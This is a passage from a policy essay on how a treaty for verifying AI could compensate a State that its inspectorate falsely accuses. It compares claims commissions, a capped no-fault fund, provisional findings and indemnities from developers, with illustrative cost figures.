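A claims commission is a panel that decides claims under rules fixed beforehand. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council created one that awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants. It could work on that scale because the Council had already declared Iraq liable and reserved part of Iraq's oil revenue to pay the awards. An AI treaty would likewise have to settle the rule of liability and the source of the money before the first accusation.

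An AI treaty should make its claims commission's awards binding in advance and name someone to appoint members if a party refuses. Under the Space Liability Convention, either side can demand a three-member commission after a year of failed negotiations, but the award binds them only if both have agreed to be bound. The UN's model agreement for peacekeeping provides for a standing claims commission, but the UN had never set one up by the time the Haitian victims asked for compensation.

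The treaty could also oblige the inspectorate to show the commission its test logs in confidence, despite the inviolability of its archives. The commission could hear companies as well as governments. *The third-party liability of international organisations*, a Leiden dissertation on claims by private parties, argues for a "complete remedy system" to counterbalance immunity. Such a commission would fit that aim, and defenders of immunity should find it easier to accept than lawsuits in twenty countries.

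### A no-fault fund with a cap

A fund could compensate a falsely accused state without deciding whether anyone had been careless. Oil importers already finance international funds for the victims of tanker spills. These funds pay up to a fixed limit per incident, without proof of fault, and accept some claims for purely economic loss, such as the income fishers lose when a spill stops them from working. If valid claims exceed the limit, all claimants receive the same proportion of their claims.

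Members of an AI treaty could fund compensation on the same scale they use for the inspectorate's budget. The accused State would have to prove only that the finding was false and caused its loss. The treaty would need a separate rule for findings that compliance could not be verified, because such a finding can be true even when the State has complied. It should also bar payment to a State that blocked a retest.

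Such a fund would give members a financial reason to insist on careful testing. In the example of 2,000 evaluations, an independent second test cut the false alarms from about 20 to about one. If every false alarm became a finding and cost the fund $100 million, the second test would reduce the total cost from about $2 billion to about $100 million.

Inspectors would have less reason to hide a mistake, since a payment would not imply that they had done anything wrong. Supporters of responsibility might object that the organization could pay to avoid admitting a breach. The treaty could therefore let State A accept the money and still ask the commission to declare that the inspectorate had broken its obligations. The fund could also recover part of each payment from States that had stopped trade without waiting for a second test, to satisfy those who blame the acting governments.

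### Measures that prevent or shorten the loss

State A lost an average of $4.4 million a day, so a correction ten days earlier would have saved it about $44 million if its suppliers had resumed shipments at once. A treaty could require the inspectorate to correct a false finding within, say, five days and to notify everyone who had received it. This duty would cost little and would fill a gap in the general law, because refusing to correct the finding would then plainly be a breach. Supporters of all three positions could accept it.

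A treaty could go further and make initial findings provisional. The secretariat would report them confidentially to the members, who would promise not to restrict trade until a second team had repeated the test by a different method. Inspectors could then report suspicions earlier and with less fear, because a false alarm would do less damage.

A guilty State could use the time taken by a retest to finish training its model or hide it. The treaty could reduce this risk by freezing the suspect model, rather than the State's trade, during the retest. Similarly, the technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues can pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities. They also concede that no agreement can stop a State from taking action it considers necessary for its security. A standstill would therefore probably hold for ordinary alarms but fail in a crisis.

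Binding advisory opinions would be less useful. An AI treaty could make ICJ opinions binding, as the immunity agreements do, and require its governing body to request one whenever an accused State asked. The opinion could settle whether a finding was lawful, but State A would need another procedure to set the amount of compensation. The opinion would also come too late to save much trade, since the Court took almost nine months in the Cumaraswamy case.

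#### Indemnities from developers

The treaty could bar the inspectorate from using an AI grader unless its developer promised to cover part of the losses caused by a defect in it. A $50 million indemnity would cover half of a $100 million award from the fund. Small developers might be unable to offer an indemnity, which would leave the inspectorate with fewer suppliers and less chance of finding two independent tests.

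The indemnity could also bias the results. A developer that paid only for false alarms would have a reason to build a grader that rarely raised an alarm at all. The contract should therefore penalize missed violations too, for instance those found by regularly testing the grader on models known to exceed the threshold.

### State A's $400 million under different designs

Suppose State A pays 2 per cent of the inspectorate's costs, and State A's losses accrue evenly over 90 days. The fund pays half of any proven loss, up to $100 million per finding. Under the provisional procedure, the three States may suspend shipments during the 15-day retest and resume them when the retest clears State A.

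| Design | Total loss | Paid to State A | Who pays | Cost left with State A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, careless inspectorate | $400 million | $400 million | All members, through the budget | $8 million |
| Full liability, careful inspectorate | $400 million | Nothing | Nobody | $400 million |
| Capped no-fault fund | $400 million | $100 million | All members, through the fund | $302 million |
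| Provisional finding with the same fund | $67 million | $33 million | All members, through the fund | $34 million |

State A does best under full liability if it can prove carelessness, and worst if it cannot. On average, full liability would leave it better off than the capped fund only if its chance of proving carelessness exceeded 25 per cent, and better off than the provisional procedure only if that chance exceeded about 93 per cent. The second threshold is so high because the provisional procedure prevents $333 million of the loss.

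The figures depend on the cap and retest time, which are both invented. A fund with a $300 million cap would pay State A $200 million for the full 90 days, and members would have to decide whether the extra protection was worth higher contributions. If the retest took 60 days, the provisional procedure would save much less.

### Would liability make inspectors too cautious?

Opponents of compensation argue that it would discourage inspectors from reporting real violations, as lawsuits might. They also fear that a large award could exhaust the inspectorate's budget. If the inspectorate spent $200 million a year, one award of $400 million would consume two years' funding and might end inspections.

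Medicine offers some evidence that liability changes professional behaviour. In a 1996 study of elderly Americans with serious heart disease, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that direct limits on malpractice liability in US states reduced medical spending by 5 to 9 per cent, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. This suggests that doctors had been ordering treatment and tests partly to protect themselves. Liability might similarly lead an inspectorate to run an unnecessary third test, or to run the second test that would have cleared State A. The comparison is loose, because patients can sue doctors personally, while the designs above leave inspectors immune.

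The IAEA's record gives little support to the objection that liability would discourage findings of non-compliance. Since the 1970s its safeguards agreements have allowed claims for damage under international law, and its Board has still found several States in non-compliance. But because the possibility of a claim has been remote, this record is weak evidence of how the Agency would behave if it regularly had to pay compensation.

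Supporters of compensation reply that States are less likely to join a treaty that doesn't compensate them for errors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence against a strong version of this claim, because it promises no compensation for a false finding and yet has 193 parties, according to *Article III* of the earlier AI draft. An AI treaty that denied chips to non-parties, as both drafts do, would give States an even stronger reason to join.

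The reply is more convincing about cooperation after a State has joined the treaty. A government that expects no remedy if inspectors wrongly accuse it has reason to give them only what the treaty requires. Iran's suspension of inspections in 2025 is weak evidence for this, because the attacks on its nuclear sites contributed so much to that decision.

The budget objection is easier to answer than the one about caution. Members could keep the fund separate from the inspectorate's budget, so that no award would reduce the number of inspections. The inspectorate might then take less care, since the fund would pay for its mistakes. Charging it a small share of each award could preserve some of its incentive to be careful. At 5 per cent, the inspectorate would pay $5 million of a $100 million award, enough to make managers look into errors such as a failure to repeat a test.
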